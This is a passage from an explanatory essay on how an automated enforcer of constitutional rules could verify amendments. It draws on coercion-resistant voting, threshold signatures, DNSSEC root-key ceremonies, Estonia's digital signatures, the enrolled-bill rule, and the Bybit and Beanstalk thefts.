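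In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a stronger approach, which gives each voter a secret credential and lets them invent fake ones. A threatened voter can vote with a fake one. The system accepts the ballot as normal but drops it during the count, after shuffling all the ballots so that nobody can trace which ones it dropped.

This protection has several costs:

- Voters need a private moment to receive the real credential, and they have to keep it hidden and lie convincingly about the fake.
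- The system cannot tell a voter whether a ballot used the real credential, because the coercer might see the answer too. A voter who mistypes the credential may never find out that the vote did not count.
- The original design compared every ballot with every other to find duplicates. For a million ballots that is about 500 billion comparisons. Later designs are faster, but they often rely on more trusted parties.

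Researchers are still finding faults in newer designs. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in the Loki protocol and concludes that voters need secrets agreed in advance to resist a coercer who arrives at the last minute.

*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) accepts weaker protection against vote-buying and coercion in exchange for an accurate count and a system ordinary people can understand. It argues that large-scale vote-buying would become public, so the authorities could respond, and that postal voting and smartphones already let people prove how they voted. The point about postal voting and smartphones is reasonable, but the first argument assumes that the authorities want to stop the coercion, which is a poor assumption if they are the ones repealing a term limit. For an amendment, a private booth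 with paper ballots is probably the better choice, even though it is less convenient.

### What a machine could check for itself

Suppose Colorado audits a vote on an amendment and gives an enforcer the manifests, the machines' ballot records, the hashes, the die rolls and the auditors' reports. The enforcer could then verify by calculation that:

- the files match the hashes that counties submitted before the die rolls;
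- the ballot records add up to the reported totals, and there are as many records as ballots in the manifests;
- the 20-digit number leads to exactly the ballots on the published list, using the state's open-source software;
- the auditors reported on every ballot on that list, and their reports satisfy the risk limit for the majority this amendment needs.

With an end-to-end verifiable system, it could also check the encrypted tally and the proofs. It would still have to take the following on trust:

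- **The auditors read the right ballots.** Ottoboni and colleagues point out that anyone can later check which ballots the program selected, but only observers can confirm that the auditors examined those ballots.
- **The random number was fair.** The enforcer could reduce this dependence by supplying some of the digits itself after the counties have submitted their files.
- **The paper is complete and unaltered.** The enforcer could read the custody logs, but people write them.
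- **The paper shows what voters chose.** This is more plausible for ballots that people marked by hand than for printouts they may not have read.
- **The voters were eligible and free.** Nearly 95 per cent of Colorado's voters used mail-in ballots in 2026. People can fill these in at home, where election officials cannot see whether anyone is standing over them.

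## Root-key ceremonies, a lost election key and the Bybit theft: authorization by several people

An audit can establish how people voted, but somebody still has to send the enforcer the result. In the opening example, the speaker's office signs that message alone, so anyone who steals or seizes its key can announce a repeal. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve the message, but then a genuine amendment will go unrecognized if too few of them can sign.

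### From two launch keys to a shared secret

Armies and banks required authorization by several people long before computers. In a US missile launch centre, two officers had to turn keys in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. The US military's two-person rule also requires each person to be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step, so a second person who doesn't understand the task doesn't count.

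Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, applies a similar rule to a single key. Suppose a clerk wants to divide the speaker's private key, which was 7 in the toy example, among three people so that any two can recover it. The clerk picks a secret random step, say 3, and starts at 7 on a clock face numbered 0 to 10. Three steps forward land on 10, then 2, then 5, and each person gets one of these numbers.

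The first two holders can work out that the step from 10 to 2 is 3, so they move back 3 from 10 and find the key, 7. The first holder alone knows only the number 10, which fits every possible key. If the key were 4, for instance, the step would be 6. To require three holders, the clerk would also change the step by a secret amount each time.

Anyone who put the key back together to sign a message could keep a copy. A threshold signature avoids this because the key holders work on the message separately, and at least k of the n holders must take part. The simplest version requires all n. For example, the key 7 can be split into 3 and 4. If the hash of the repeal is 4, as before, one holder computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 after division by 33. The other computes 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature that the whole key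 produced.

The enforcer checks this signature as usual and generally cannot tell which holders took part. That protects holders from retaliation but makes fraud harder to investigate. Multi-signature systems instead collect a separate signature from each person and count the signatures.

### The key at the top of the internet's address book

The domain name system (DNS) turns website names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that software can check whether an answer is authentic. The trust anchor for DNSSEC is the root key signing key (KSK), which is managed by IANA, a department of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, people gather about four times a year to use this key, usually to sign the working keys that will sign the top level of the DNS for three months.

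The root key is inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN. At least three of them must take part in a ceremony, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Staff open two safes. One holds the devices, and the other holds locked boxes containing the officers' smart cards. Each officer has the key to one box.
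2. An administrator follows a published script line by line while witnesses record the time of each step and any departure from the script.
3. Three officers' cards activate the device.
4. A representative of Verisign, the company that manages the working keys, confirms their hash aloud, and everyone present compares it with the hash on the screen.
5. The device signs the working keys, and staff lock everything away in numbered bags. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the recording.

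The recording lets outsiders check that the right people followed the script, but not what happened inside the device. Auditors also review the controls, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. Participants in the ceremony approve only the working keys, so it does not show whether the addresses those keys later sign are correct.

In February 2020 a lock failed on one of the California safes, and the ceremony took place a few days late. The delay did not need to affect internet users, because IANA signs keys well in advance. On 12 November 2026, for example, it was due to sign the working keys for the first quarter of 2027, seven weeks before anyone would need them. An amendment procedure with a deadline needs similar spare time for delays.

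The root key itself changed on 11 October 2026, the date ICANN (2026) had announced in May. According to ICANN, the key had been replaced only once before. That first replacement was postponed from 2017 to 2018 because some verifiers did not seem to have the new key yet. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* reports that the first replacement disrupted far fewer users than expected.

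For the 2026 change, ICANN published the new key 21 months in advance. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, predicted that most people would never notice the change, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days after the switch that it had gone as planned, although ICANN had heard of problems on some systems and was still assessing them. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

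### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers with Helios, an encrypted voting system. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts to produce a result. One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and declared the election void.

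The votes were intact, and the election's public page showed that two trustees had supplied their parts and one had not. IACR had required all three so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and list of voters. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and they had a written procedure. Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as trustee. The rerun evidently worked, since IACR now lists officers whose terms began in 2026.

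If a rule requires every trustee's key, any trustee can block the result. A trustee who expected to dislike the result could destroy a key and call it an accident. Nobody has suggested that Yung did this, but an enforcer would find the same part missing in either case. Rerunning the vote may produce a different result, because people may change their minds or not vote again. A professional society can accept that risk more easily than a country in which the losing side held one of the keys.

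Lowering the threshold takes more than changing a setting. According to a paper abstract posted by IACR (2024), one of the few published methods for election trustees to create a threshold key together was insecure.

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar failure in the federal vote of 8 March 2026. Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026) lists 2,048 electronic votes as unreadable and uncounted. Officials had first given the number as about 1,800 and a day later as 2,048, according to a question in the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt. A government spokesperson told Swissinfo that officials had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none had worked. The canton attributed the failure to its own access to the electronic ballot box, not to Swiss Post's voting system. Prosecutors opened an investigation into possible electoral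 fraud, according to Swissinfo, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year.

If three sticks each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail about once in 8,000 times. A shared cause, such as the same faulty file or procedure, is a more likely explanation than bad luck. An enforcer could still accept the national result on any question where the margin was more than 2,048 votes. The same reasoning applies to Venezuela, where González's lead was larger than the number of votes on the missing sheets.

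### How many approvals to require

Let *p* be the chance that a hacker, briber or kidnapper controls a given holder's key, and *q* the chance that a given holder cannot sign when needed. If these problems strike holders independently, a rule that needs *k* approvals from *n* holders fails with these probabilities:

- false acceptance = the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*
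- false rejection = the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The first sum is the chance that an attacker controls enough keys to forge an approval. The second is the chance that enough holders are missing to leave fewer than *k*.

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent. Under a three-of-three rule, an attacker needs every key, and the chance of that is 0.01³, or 0.0001 per cent. But the rule also fails if anyone is missing, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of false acceptance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of false rejection is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent.

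| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 5% |
| Three of three (IACR's first election) | 0.0001% | 14% |
| Two of three (IACR's rerun) | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Three of six | 0.002% | 0.009% |
| Three of seven (root key, at each site) | 0.003% | 0.0006% |

On these figures, IACR's new rule makes a lockout about 20 times less likely and collusion about 300 times more likely. Both are less likely under three-of-five than under two-of-three, so adding holders can reduce both errors. But each new holder is another person to choose, protect and eventually replace. A compromised holder might also refuse to sign, which would make the true rates of false rejection slightly higher.

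### Bybit's signers and the screens they trusted

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept funds in a multi-signature wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of six signers had to approve a transaction. In the table, such a rule has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of false acceptance. On 21 February 2025 thieves took US$1.46 billion from the wallet, a theft that major news reports called the largest ever of cryptocurrency, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

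The thieves tampered with the web page on which signers reviewed transactions, so they did not need to steal three keys. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer but were approving a request that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which attributes the theft to North Korea, adds that the altered page targeted only Bybit, so the wallet provider's other customers saw no sign of it. The thieves emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or about two and a half minutes.

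In effect, the signers had amended the wallet's constitution. The wallet followed its rules, because it received enough valid signatures from the right keys. Those signatures showed which data had been signed, but not whether the signers understood it. The fourth question, whether the participants acted freely, therefore has to cover deception as well as threats.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists thefts of US$230 million from WazirX and US$50 million from Radiant Capital, in which attackers also targeted people and procedures rather than flaws in the code. Under the military's two-person rule, Bybit's signers would not have qualified as adequate checks on each other, because none of them could tell from the screen that a step was wrong.

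The hash comparison in the root-key ceremony is a better model. Before signing a repeal, each holder could get the text from a separate source, hash it on equipment that shares no software with the others', and compare the results in person. Before applying the approved text, the enforcer could also publish a plain description of what the text would change and allow longer for objections than the two and a half minutes that were too short for Bybit.

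### Shared software, employers and governments

Now suppose that half of each holder's 1 per cent risk comes from software they all use, so one attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of deceiving all of them. The chance of false acceptance is then about 0.5 per cent under three-of-three, 5,000 times the earlier figure, and 0.51 per cent under two-of-three. Requiring more signatures would barely help, because a hundred signers using that software would all see the same false information.

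An employer can have the same effect. Curvegrid presumes that Bybit's three signers were all Bybit employees. Colleagues tend to use the same network and trust the same internal messages, and a manager can order them all to sign and can dismiss anyone who refuses.

A government can arrest or compel every holder within its reach. The root key's officers come from many countries, but the devices are all kept at two sites in the United States, so a US court order could cover all of them.

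Holders can also become unavailable at the same time. In spring 2020 the pandemic kept root-key officers from travelling, so some sent ICANN's staff the keys to the boxes that held their cards. The April ceremony signed enough working keys for nine months. This was a sensible way to keep the DNS running, and a public recording made abuse less likely, but for that ceremony the staff could use cards that are normally outside their control.

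For an amendment, the key holders should have different employers, equipment and interests. Suppose the government and the opposition each choose two holders, a court chooses a fifth, and three must sign. If the parties disagree, the court's holder decides, much like the fifteenth commissioner in 1877. If the government controls the court, it can approve an amendment alone.

Key holders who oppose an amendment may also refuse to sign it even though parliament passed it. The duty to certify or refuse with reasons should therefore apply to them too, so that the enforcer can tell a dispute from a lost key.

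### Replacing the holders over decades

An enforcer might go twenty years without receiving an amendment. If each holder has a 3 per cent chance per year of dying, leaving or losing a key, and nobody replaces them, each has a 54 per cent chance of still being able to sign after twenty years (0.97²⁰). Under a two-of-three rule, there would then be a 43 per cent chance that too few holders remained to authorize an amendment. Regular practice ceremonies would reveal a missing key while enough others remained to replace it. IANA's published agendas include the replacement of five of the fourteen crypto officers between November 2023 and November 2025, and list two new holders of the shares that protect the key's backup.

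The holders can renew their shares without changing the key. In the clock example the shares were 10, 2 and 5. If someone adds 4 to the first, 8 to the second and 12 to the third, they become 3, 10 and 6. The step is now 7, and moving back 7 from 3 still gives the key, 7. An old share no longer works with a new one, so a thief who steals one share this year and another next year learns nothing useful. But two former holders who kept their old shares could still combine them to recover the key, so over decades it is safer to replace the key as well.

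The enforcer then needs a reason to trust the new key. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, much DNS software accepts a new root key once it has been published with the current key's signature for a set period. The standard period is 30 days. If a thief uses a stolen current key to introduce a key of their own, the wait gives the rightful holders time to notice and revoke the stolen key.

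A verifier that is switched off for years will miss these handovers. This is a problem for the plan to keep an AI enforcer faithful by reloading its original version, because that version would trust only the original key. Operators could give it a chain of signatures linking each key to the next, but if the oldest signature method had become breakable in the meantime, anyone could forge a chain.

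Equipment and methods become outdated, as keys do. IANA made a replacement root key in 2023 but abandoned it after the manufacturer discontinued the devices IANA used. ICANN is now considering a different signature algorithm. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes responses ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

Appointments are a slower way to gain the same control. A president who fills each vacancy could have enough friendly key holders within a few years, without breaking any rule or stealing any key. Letting the remaining holders choose new ones would prevent this, but they could become a closed group accountable to nobody. Staggered terms and several appointing bodies are probably better, provided that no party controls all of those bodies for long.

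If the root key were permanently lost, ICANN could make a new one and software companies could distribute it in updates. The disruption might be severe, but people could repair it because they control the computers that check the key. Nobody could make such a repair to an enforcer that can't be edited, so losing too many keys would accidentally make its constitution permanently unamendable. Its designers would need to include a recovery procedure from the start, with different keyholders and a longer wait than an ordinary amendment, because an attacker could try to use that procedure too.

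## Estonia's signed laws: digital identity and official records as trust anchors

Dividing a key among several holders helps only if the enforcer knows that the key belongs to parliament. A state can establish this by issuing digital identities and publishing an official record of its laws, and few states have done more of both than Estonia. Most of its 1.3 million people have a state identity card they can use to sign documents. The official text of its laws is the online edition of the State Gazette, the *Riigi Teataja*.

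### From the final vote to the State Gazette

A bill goes through three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's 101-seat parliament. Before the third, a committee prepares the final text and may make only linguistic and technical corrections. Under Riigi Teataja's *Riigikogu Rules of Procedure and Internal Rules Act* (2020), the speaker has five working days after the final vote to sign the law. The president then proclaims it or sends it back. The act governing the gazette (Riigi Teataja, 2025) gives officials one working day to submit a proclaimed law and the publisher seven more to publish it. Laws generally take effect on the tenth day after publication, according to Riigikogu's *Legislative work*.

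Little of this requires a digital signature. The gazette act does not require one on the published text, and it requires the publisher to keep the original texts of laws on paper, which suggests that the official signatures are in ink. ERR News' *President Kersti Kaljulaid gives first ever digital signature in Antarctica* reports that Kaljulaid digitally signed a resolution there, but the resolution was a list of state awards, not a law. Lithuania deliberately excluded laws and presidential decrees from its electronic signing system. Its president had argued that giving up handwritten signatures on key state documents would be unsafe, according to 15min's *Lithuanian parliament backs president's veto on e-signing of legal acts*.

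A machine could still check something at each step.

| Step | What a machine could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The hash of the version on parliament's website | An improper change made before the third reading |
| Vote | Whether the named votes add up to the required majority | Threats against members |
| Speaker's signature | Whether the signed text matches the one members voted on | A forged signature, if it sees only a scan |
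| Proclamation | The date and number of the president's decision | Pressure on the president |
| Publication | The gazette reference and the order of the dates | A false entry by the publisher |

For example, Riigi Teataja's *Kriminaalmenetluse seadustiku ja väärteomenetluse seadustiku muutmise seadus* (2023), a criminal procedure law, shows that parliament passed it on 22 February, the president proclaimed it on 1 March by decision 271, and the gazette published it on 11 March. If officials submitted it on 2 March, the publisher had until 13 March, so the dates fit the timetable, although a forger who knew the timetable could also choose dates that fit.

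Comparing texts is a stronger check. President Alar Karis refused to proclaim changes to the Employment Contracts Act because someone had altered the text after the vote. According to ERR News' *President refuses to proclaim Employment Contracts Act amendments*, a clause on flexible working hours referred to subsection 7 when members approved it but to subsection 6 when it reached the president, which changed what an employment contract had to contain. A notice attached to the law disclosed the correction, but Karis argued that officials cannot rewrite a clear text to match what they think parliament meant. The Riigikogu's *Töölepingu seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025) is the public version from the third reading. An enforcer that compared it with the signed law would have found the altered digit even without the notice.

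The same comparison would have missed a fault in changes to the Aliens Act, where a committee replaced "spouse" with "close relative" between the second and third readings, when it was allowed to correct only small errors. Karis sent that law back as well, but ERR News' *Rigiikogu passes Aliens Act amendments unchanged* reports that parliament passed the same text again by 47 votes to 33. Sending a law back can delay it and publicize a fault, but it does not stop a determined majority from passing it again.

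A text can also match the vote exactly and still be a mistake. In December 2025 parliament changed the gambling tax and accidentally left online casinos untaxed for 2026. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* explains that the clause applied the tax to "skill games" and omitted games of chance. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) reports that parliament voted to correct it in February. An enforcer should have applied the faulty text until then. If it could correct laws to match what legislators probably intended, anyone who could influence how it judged that intent could change the law without a vote.

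### The identity card and its certificates

Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board issues the identity cards. A chip on each card holds two private keys, one for logging in to services and one for signing documents, and each has its own PIN. In 2017, SK ID Solutions, a private company, was the certification authority that vouched for the matching public keys. An older version of the Riigi Teataja's *Electronic Identification and Trust Services for Electronic Transactions Act* required such companies to check an applicant's identity document and refuse service if they doubted it.

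The certificate gives the cardholder's name but not the office they hold. An enforcer that received a repeal signed with the speaker's card could confirm the name, but it would need another record to check whether that person was still speaker.

### The 2017 card flaw

RSA keys, like the speaker's key in the toy example, depend on two secret prime numbers that nobody can guess. The chips in Estonian cards issued from October 2014 generated primes using a shortcut that gave them a hidden pattern. If a chip used only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 30, an attacker would have only 18 primes below 1,000 to try instead of 168. The product of two such primes, which is part of the public key, would also leave a remainder of 1 (31 × 61 = 1,891), so an attacker could recognize a suspect key from the public key alone.

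The real pattern was more complicated but had the same two effects. Someone with enough computing power could calculate a card's private key from its public key and then sign as the holder.

An international team of researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) of a possible vulnerability in the country's ID-card chip on 30 August 2017. RIA called the risk theoretical in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), published six days later, and kept the cards in service. ERR News' *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards* (2017) put the number of valid cards at risk at 750,000, and RIA later put it at around 800,000. Local elections went ahead in October, with online voting.

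At the start of November the state suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Nobody had found a case of identity theft, but Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said the threat had become real, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. The cards remained valid as physical identification. Holders could install new keys from home, using a different method based on elliptic curves. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had received the update by 8 December.

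For nine weeks after the warning, a verifier that checked only whether a certificate was valid would have accepted any signature from a weak key, including a forged one. After the suspension, it would have rejected genuine signatures from anyone who had not yet updated their card.

As at Bybit, requiring more signatures would not have helped much. If members of parliament had affected cards at the same rate as everyone else, about 62 of the 101 had one, so an attacker who could break the keys could have forged a majority's approval. Older cards, which had a different chip, and Mobile-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card, were unaffected. A review quoted in Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) recommended using several alternatives and depending less on one platform. An enforcer could require members to sign an amendment in two ways that share no hardware.

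A second fault emerged within a year. The manufacturer had generated the keys of more than 70,000 cards outside the chip and copied them onto it, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. A signature shows that the cardholder approved a text only if no one else has the key, and the manufacturer could have kept copies of these keys.

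### Revoked keys and ageing signatures

Verifiers check whether a certificate was valid when the person signed, using a timestamp from a trusted service. If revoking a certificate cancelled all earlier signatures, one lost card could invalidate years of contracts and laws. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* argues that timestamps preserved the authenticity of older Estonian signatures in 2017 because they showed that people had signed before information about the flaw was available. As with the photographs from Nikon's camera, this assumes that no attacker had already found the flaw.

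According to RIA's *Europe needs to specify how digital signatures are given* (2019), University of Tartu researchers Tõnu Mets and Arnis Paršovs found that the time recorded in an Estonian signed file may differ from the real signing time and that someone could manipulate it. A timestamp that hasn't been manipulated shows that a signature existed by a certain time, not when the signer made it. An enforcer could also keep its own log of when each document arrived.

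Revocation gives power to whoever controls the list of revoked certificates. A government could revoke the opposition's certificates the night before a vote, and an enforcer that required valid digital signatures would not count their objections.

Signature methods weaken over decades. The usual remedy is to add a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, while the old method is still secure. Suppose an official signs an amendment in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key. An archive could timestamp the file with a quantum-resistant method in 2030 and with a better one in 2055. A verifier in 2070 would then need to trust only the newest method directly, because each timestamp shows that the earlier layer existed before anyone could forge it. If the old method fails before the archive renews the timestamp, a verifier can't tell a genuine signature from a later forgery.

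A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve keys Estonia adopted in its 2017 repair, as well as RSA keys. NIST published two standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024, and an EU roadmap from 2025 sets the end of 2030 as the target for member states to protect their high-risk systems. The new signatures are a burden for a small chip because they are much larger. One common version takes up about 3,300 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signatures on Estonian cards. An enforcer with a fixed list of accepted signature methods would eventually reject every genuine amendment, so it needs a secure way to add new methods.

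### Signed journals, version histories and the EU wallet

Some governments sign the published law itself. The electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal has been the authentic version since July 2013, and the EU attaches an electronic signature or a seal, which is an organization's equivalent of a signature. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDF copies of federal laws. Neither signature shows that the legislature approved the text, because the publisher signs whatever it receives.

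A signed file also does not show whether a newer version exists. Someone who controlled the enforcer's connection could hide a lawful amendment by continuing to send the old, correctly signed constitution. The Open Law Library, a US non-profit that publishes laws for the District of Columbia and other governments, uses a design that helps with this. It stores laws in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, in which the hash of each version depends on the one before. A separate set of signed records lists the approved versions. The library adapted these records from The Update Framework, a system for protecting software updates. Records in that system can expire, so a verifier stops trusting an old copy after a while.

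Anyone who keeps a copy of the history can also detect later tampering. If a government rewrote a law from 2020, every hash from that point on would change and no longer match the copies in libraries and law firms. The mismatch would appear even if the government signed the rewritten version with its genuine key.

Every EU member state must offer a digital identity wallet, an app for proving identity and signing documents. RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* puts the expected deadline at the end of 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no country had deployed or certified one early in the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). Latvia plans to release a first version in December, according to VARAM's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Estonia's bill, *E-identimise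 ja e-tehingute usaldusteenuste seaduse, riigilõivuseaduse ja karistusseadustiku muutmise seadus* (2026), was still a draft on 18 August. The wallets will therefore be new or unfinished at the end of the year. They could give people another way to sign and reduce dependence on one chip, but the same state would still vouch for the signer's identity.

### The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005

In the United States, the House and Senate must pass identical text before the president can sign it into law. They passed different versions of the Deficit Reduction Act, a large package of spending cuts. The Senate voted to limit Medicare payments for renting certain medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk wrote 36 months in the copy that went to the House, and the House passed that version by 216 votes to 214. A clerk then changed the number back to 13 in the final copy. The leaders of both chambers signed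 this copy as a bill that had passed Congress, and President George W. Bush signed it on 8 February 2006.

The signatures were all genuine, but the statement they supported was false. A machine that compared the texts from the two votes would have found the difference immediately.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and the courts refused to examine what the House had passed. They relied on *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark*, an 1892 case in which importers claimed that a tariff law was missing a section Congress had approved. The Supreme Court held that the signatures of the two presiding officers settle what Congress passed, a principle known as the enrolled-bill rule. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Public Citizen v. U.S. Dist. Court for the Dist. of Columbia* (2007). The U.S. Department of Justice's *OneSimpleLoan v. Spellings* notes that another appeals court and all five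 district courts that considered the issue reached the same result.

The rule lets citizens and judges rely on the published law without searching through old journals, which clerks also write and can get wrong. Without it, anyone who disliked a statute could look for a flaw in the paperwork decades later. The Court in 1892 also thought that judges owed respect to an equal branch of government. That reason was weaker in 2007, when Cabranes decided *OneSimpleLoan v. U.S. Secretary of Education*, because several members of Congress supported the challengers, though they did not speak for Congress as a whole.

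The main objection to the rule is that it lets two officials make a law that one chamber never passed. The Supreme Court considered this danger in 1892 and dismissed it as too remote. Public Citizen's lawyers also thought the courts had stretched the precedent. Rosenbaum's *Today’s DRA Court Decision Lets Constitutional Violation Stand; Public Citizen Plans Appeal* described the 1892 case as being about whether congressional journals could serve as evidence. Zieve, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2007) argued in the group's petition to the Supreme Court that the House had never passed the version Bush signed. The Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2007).

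For ordinary laws the rule is defensible, because Congress can correct a mistake with another vote. It is much riskier for a term limit, because the beneficiary of a false repeal could prevent any later correction. In 1980, Kentucky's highest court adopted a compromise that presumes a signed bill is valid but allows clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. An enforcer could use the same presumption, but compare the texts from each vote and hear objections for, say, 60 days before treating the record as final.

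### When the government controls the anchor

In Estonia, the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs publishes the gazette, and the police board issues identity cards. A government that wanted to fake an amendment could publish the false text itself. If the enforcer also required members' signatures, a certification authority cooperating with the government could create new keys and certify them in the members' names. Signatures made with those keys would pass every cryptographic check.

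Two Estonian institutions objected in 2026 to a bill that would bring more of the legislative process under one government system. The Riigikogu Kantselei, parliament's administrative office, warned in *Arvamus Riigi Teataja seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu (879 SE) kohta* (2026) that lawmaking could end up in a database whose document types and procedural stages the government would define. It wanted parliament to keep its own system and exchange data with the government's. The president's office had already declined to support the plan because nobody had agreed with it on how laws would reach the president, according to Zibo's *Arvamuse andmine Riigi Teataja seaduse muutmise seadusele* (2026).

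Neither office accused the government of planning to falsify laws. But separate records help an enforcer because a forger has to alter all of them consistently. If parliament, the president and the gazette shared one database, its administrator could change all three records at once.

Estonia keeps backups of important registers, including the gazette, in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, so that an invasion or disaster at home would not destroy them. The backups would also help prove that someone had altered an old law. But if a government published a false amendment, the system would copy that to Luxembourg too.

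Estonia has also lost control of its official record. On 20 September 1944, as German forces were withdrawing, a government led by Otto Tief published a single issue of the *Riigi Teataja*. Soviet troops took Tallinn two days later, and publication did not resume until 2 July 1990, according to the Publications Office of the EU. An enforcer that accepted only the *Riigi Teataja* would have received no new laws for almost 46 years, while one that trusted whoever governed from Tallinn would have applied Soviet law for most of that time.

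## Beanstalk: an automated system that executed a hostile amendment

An enforcer in Estonia would depend on the ministry that publishes the laws. Some blockchain-based organizations have no such publisher, because the same software applies their rules and records their votes. In April 2022, the software of one such organization, Beanstalk, gave an attacker the members' money after counting a vote correctly and following the amendment procedure exactly.

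### Voting without officials

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages money or software through smart contracts. Its members vote with tokens, which in most DAOs anyone can buy. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large DAOs. Half of them vote on-chain, meaning each vote is a blockchain transaction. In these DAOs, a change usually goes through four steps.

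1. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal, which contains a description for people to read and code for the software to run.
2. Voting opens, sometimes after a delay, and usually lasts several days. One token normally gives one vote.
3. If the proposal wins a majority and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes, anyone can tell the contract to certify it. The contract checks the count itself.
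4. After a waiting period, anyone can trigger the code, and the change takes effect.

No official counts, certifies or publishes anything. The contracts that settled bets on Venezuela's election needed an oracle to report the result, but a DAO's contract can read the votes directly from the ledger. (The other half of the 48 vote off-chain, and trusted key holders then carry out the result.)

### One transaction on 17 April 2022

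Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency, the Bean, meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited assets received votes. An emergency route allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out a proposal after only 24 hours, according to Halborn, a security firm. Beanstalk's founders described the attack at a town-hall meeting the same day.

The attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans to qualify as a proposer, then submitted two proposals. Both seemed to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine. The founders noticed the proposals but thought they were odd and harmless.

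Just over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about US$1 billion. Such a loan needs no collateral, because the blockchain reverses the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay the loan within it. In that one transaction the attacker deposited the borrowed assets, received about 67 per cent of the votes, approved the proposal, ran its code, withdrew the members' assets and repaid the loan.

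Fortune (2022) reports that this took 13 seconds and that the security firm PeckShield put the damage at US$182 million. Much of that was in Beans, which lost their value. Beanstalk's *Disclosures* reports that about US$77 million in other assets was stolen.

The two-thirds rule gave little protection because every deposit created new votes. If the other members have 100 votes, an attacker needs 100 new votes to hold half of the total and 200 to hold two-thirds. Requiring two-thirds instead of half therefore only doubled the size of the loan the attacker needed.

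An enforcer could have asked the four questions and found little wrong. The right keys had signed the votes, so the record was genuine, and the ledger showed exactly how many votes each side had. The vote had followed every step the code required. Nobody had threatened a voter, although the proposals had misled the people who read them.

The fault lay in who held the votes. For a few seconds, two-thirds of them belonged to someone who would have no stake in Beanstalk once the transaction ended. The third question, whether the procedure was valid, must therefore cover who was entitled to vote and how they gained that right.

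### The argument that code is the rule

Some people would deny that this was an illegitimate amendment. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took more than US$100 million from Mango Markets, another blockchain project, by manipulating the price of its token. He called this a "highly profitable trading strategy" that the code allowed, according to a second report by Fortune (2022). Mango's members voted to let him keep US$47 million if he returned the other US$67 million.

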